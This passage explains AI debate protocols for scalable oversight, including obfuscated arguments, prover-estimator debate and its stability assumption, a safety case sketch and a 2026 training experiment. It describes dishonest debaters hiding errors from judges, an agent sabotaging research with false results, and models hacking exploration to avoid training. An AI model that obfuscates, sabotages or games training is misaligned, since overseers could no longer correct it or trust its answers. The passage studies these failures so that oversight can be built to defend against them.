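1. The first debater writes out everything it did, including its prediction of what a person would say wherever the instructions call for judgement.
2. The second debater names one step that it says is wrong.
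3. The judge checks that step, putting at most one question to a person. The first debater wins if the step is right and loses if it is wrong.

An honest second debater can follow the same instructions and compare the two records line by line. The first difference is the error, so finding it requires no insight. If the task has T steps, the honest side needs time roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of questions a person must answer doesn't grow with T. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. People don't always agree, so in a fuller version the first debater predicts the probability that a person would answer "yes", and the second can dispute it.

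The honest debater must therefore be able to carry out the whole argument and predict a person's answer at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their 2023 result. A model that answers a question by recognising patterns may have no written argument of manageable length. The post on oracles suggests that an argument a person could check might be as long as all the model's training text. The rules don't defeat obfuscated arguments on questions like this, because neither side can write out a full argument.

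### How recursion brings the problem back

The obvious way to shorten the debate is to let the first debater use steps that only an AI can judge, and expand a step into pieces a human can judge only when the second debater challenges it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an argument with 1,000 such steps, each of which expands into 1,000 pieces. Writing everything out takes a million pieces. If the second debater challenges one step and the first expands only that one, the debate needs 2,000.

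To model this, the post adds a second oracle that represents what the debaters know and can return "I don't know". The first debater can now build an argument from 1,000 questions that neither side can answer, and fill in an answer to each. If exactly one answer is wrong, the second debater can't tell which to challenge. It would have to expand all 1,000, which brings the total back to a million.

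The post explores one remedy, in which the second debater tests whether its opponent can answer questions of this kind. In the factoring example, the second debater could multiply two primes it chose and give the product to a fresh copy of the first debater. If the copy claims that no range of numbers contains a factor, the second debater can reveal a factor. The remedy requires test questions that have a known answer and look just like the real ones. For some cryptographic puzzles, nobody can make such questions efficiently, so the remedy does not work in general.

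### Making the prover find the mistake

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep recursion but relieve the honest opponent of having to find the error. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
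2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then offers subclaims that would settle the matter.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A consistency check compares what these probabilities imply about the main claim with the estimator's earlier probability for it. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
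5. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the new main claim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover again gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was and whether the prover predicted the direction.

The prover also receives a small opening reward if the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and each check is worth more than the previous one by a fixed factor.

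### Twenty subclaims and one error

Suppose the correct answer is no, but the prover answers yes. It offers 20 subclaims that all have to be true. One is false, and neither player knows which. The debate has a single split, and each stage is worth a quarter of the next, so the final check is worth 1, the consistency check 1/4, and the opening reward 1/16.

The estimator gives "yes" a probability of zero, so the prover gets no opening reward. It then treats exactly one of the 20 subclaims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This gives every subclaim a 95 percent chance of being true, while the main claim is still certainly false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check.

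The prover now has to pick a subclaim and say whether the estimate of 95 percent is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Answering no would have earned the prover the opening reward of 0.0625. Obfuscating therefore earns less on average than answering truthfully, and the estimator does not have to find the false subclaim.

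Adding another level doesn't help the prover. If the prover splits its chosen subclaim into 20 further subclaims and hides the possible error among them in the same way, the estimator spreads its 5 percent doubt evenly across them, giving each 0.25 percent. The prover still can't identify where the estimator is wrong.

### The same doubt against an honest prover

An estimator can also spread doubt dishonestly. Suppose the correct answer is yes and the prover honestly offers 20 subclaims, all true and all necessary. The estimator could again call the main claim false and give each subclaim 95 percent. The prover can now say "too low" with confidence, but it gains only 0.05, less than the 0.0625 an honest estimator would have lost, so the estimator does better by lying.

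The protocol's stability assumption excludes this case by requiring that small doubts about the subclaims never add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε. With 20 necessary subclaims, ρ is 20, because a 5 percent doubt about each is enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

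A conclusion that rests on a majority vote is more stable. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, or one-sixth of all the studies. To reject the conclusion consistently, an estimator would have to assign a 25 percent chance of error to every favourable study, so ρ is 4. The table applies the payments from the earlier example to each case.

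| Correct answer | Prover | Estimator | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Answers no honestly | Honest | 0.0625 |
| No | Answers yes, with one false subclaim hidden among 20 | Honest, spreads its doubt | 0 |
| Yes | Answers yes, with 20 necessary subclaims | Dishonest, spreads false doubt | 0.05 |
| Yes | Answers yes, with two-thirds of studies in favour | Dishonest, spreads false doubt | 0.25 |

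In the last row, the estimator loses four times as much by lying as by being honest. Making each check worth 20 times the one before would also protect the 20-step argument. But the opening reward in a five-level debate would then be one part in 64 million, which would provide almost no training signal.

Ordinary mathematical proofs violate the assumption, since one false lemma can ruin a proof even if the rest is sound. So does a majority vote in which 50 of 99 papers support a claim, since changing one paper's vote would reverse the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in the proof-checking language Lean and use prover-estimator debate only for empirical claims. They also argue that we should distrust any argument that combines many imprecise human judgements and fails if one of them is slightly off.

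In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language account of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) add that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth. They caution that someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that reuse the same flawed dataset could all be wrong.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem has a completeness part and a soundness part. For completeness, if the prover has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it, then by being honest it can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of levels. For soundness, whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. To get the highest reward, the prover should therefore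 answer correctly.

Soundness does not require stability. If an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it, whether it is honest or obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is unavoidable because the protocol can't distinguish unstable honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A developer could at least notice the problem, since the prover's average reward would fall below a known threshold.

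The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a prover could still get away with an error on a particular one. The theorem also shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The proof builds the estimator by correcting its probabilities whenever the prover can tell them from the truth, which requires knowing the truth. In practice, training would have to produce something equivalent.

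The estimator may also need a lot of computation. Spreading doubt evenly was easy in the example because the error was equally likely to be anywhere, but a prover could use more complicated patterns. The proof's upper bound on computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about 10^18 for 20, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q stays small.

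The theorem has changed since 2025. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main result. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Objections to the protocol

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. She thought the difficulty had always been with completeness. Anyone can avoid being fooled if they ignore arguments that might be obfuscated, but she and Christiano wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. She did not think the protocol solved their original examples.

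Irving agreed with her comment. According to the post, the result leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, was less convinced and asked whether the result shouldn't considerably reassure people who had worried about soundness. Both positions seem reasonable. The theorem is good news for a developer who fears that training will reward obfuscation, but it offers little to one who hopes to supervise long chains of reasoning.

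Barnes also thought obfuscation might matter less if obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims are hard to construct in practice, or if debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought it plausible that the honest side in her own physics debates had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. As a counterexample to the second possibility, she mentioned a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translation, which may know what a sentence means without having a compact, stable argument for it.

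Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the 20-subclaim example, such a prover would pick the false subclaim, say that 95 percent was too high, and earn 0.95, far more than it could by answering correctly. Irving replied that the theory assumes two players with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of a model. He thought that letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context should stop the prover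 from hiding things. He accepted that the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger model.

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of judges with a consistent bias, such as rating unpleasant claims as improbable. Because the prover chooses the subclaims, it could pick ones the judge will get wrong. The estimator would then have to contradict either the judge or its own earlier estimates. Irving called this a big issue. He described debate as a faster way to get the result of a huge computation built from human judgements, so if those judgements are systematically wrong, the result may be wrong too.

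### Can better rules remove the assumption?

The newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* fixes some of these weaknesses. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Its opponent can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate outright, or pick a subclaim to pursue. In the drug example, suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of the studies are favourable when at most half are. At least a quarter of the studies it lists as favourable must then be unfavourable, so an opponent who picks a study from that list at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. When some subclaims matter more than others, the opponent can use a mathematical procedure to decide how to choose.

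Honesty is now the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's winning strategy may depend on which prover it faces. The paper predicts that the new kind of equilibrium will be easier to reach in training.

Catching a lie may still take many debates. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest opponent might find the false claim in only one debate out of 1,024, so the protocol repeats the debate until the opponent is very unlikely to miss it. About 3,000 repetitions would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. Because the liar could win nearly all of these debates, a training setup would have to base the reward on the whole set rather than on each debate separately.

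The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people questions without knowing how the answers relate. On an argument with 20 necessary subclaims at each of five levels, ρ is as large as the number of subclaims, and finding the error takes on the order of 20^5, or 3.2 million, queries, as many as checking the whole argument. The need for the stability assumption is therefore not specific to one protocol. To make honest, delicate arguments win, theorists would have to use some structure in the subject matter or in human judgement that current models of debate leave out.

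### How a safety case would use the protocol

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows how much else has to go right before such a theorem makes an AI system safe. Buhl, Pfau and their co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute imagine an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it with false results. The argument for its safety has four parts:

- Training has brought both debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
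- With those strategies, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps that fraction small.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The second part relies on prover-estimator debate or something like it. The sketch compares the protocol with an imaginary process that explores every possible subclaim and asks a person about each. That process would expose an obfuscated argument because it would eventually reach the bad step. Debate is supposed to give the same result with far less work, which it can't do if obfuscation wins. The sketch's space for evidence that the relevant questions are stable is still blank.

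The first part depends on training, not on how the rules are worded. A good rule makes obfuscation lose to the best estimator, but a half-trained estimator might not have learned to spread its uncertainty about the conclusion across the subclaims. If it gives every subclaim a 99.9 percent probability despite that uncertainty, the obfuscating prover can collect a reward. The sketch cites proofs that players can quickly find the best strategies in simple games with an explicit list of moves, but acknowledges that debate between language models is not such a game.

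A model might also avoid trying some rewarding strategies so that training won't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The sketch proposes several checks, such as sampling many outputs from a trusted model to see what rewards are available, or training the estimator further while keeping the prover fixed. According to the sketch, though, nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee. It also notes that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a prover might use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. By its own assessment, the sketch is not enough to make a strong safety case today.

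### An attempt to train the two players

In 2026, Guan and Hou tested whether language models could learn this game. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, as prover and estimator. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models, rather than a person, judged the final subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each claim in a batch. After every iteration, the researchers trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. This score is zero for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50 percent. Every fifth iteration, they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for breaking claims down in ways that led to the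 right answer.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Larger versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the eight-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though it could read the passage.

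Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They write in their abstract that the players converged on degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The reported measurements don't support the claim of convergence well, because the prover barely changed. It was updated once every five iterations, so it received at most about 20 updates in the main run. By comparison, the Qwen critic in the mathematics debates took about 50 training steps to learn to attack every solution.

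The theorem assumes a prover that can break claims down sensibly and an estimator that plays well against it. In this experiment the subclaims were often incoherent and the estimator was close to guessing, so the failure is not evidence against the theorem. The researchers say they do not regard the result as a refutation of the framework. They also trained the estimator on correct labels for the subclaims, whereas in the theory its reward is the opposite of the prover's.

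The implementation explains most of the failure. The models were small, the prover had few updates, and errors by the judge models added noise to the rewards. The result still supports a more limited warning about training, because even with direct supervision, the estimator did not learn to give reliable probabilities for free-form subclaims, which the protocol depends on. A stronger model might learn to do this, but the safety case needs evidence that it does.

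The experiment also couldn't show whether the rules discourage obfuscation, because Guan and Hou didn't measure it and kept the debates shallow to save computation. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then checking that the prover can produce coherent subclaims, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would test for obfuscation only once both players can learn together, using deep trees of subclaims with hidden flaws.
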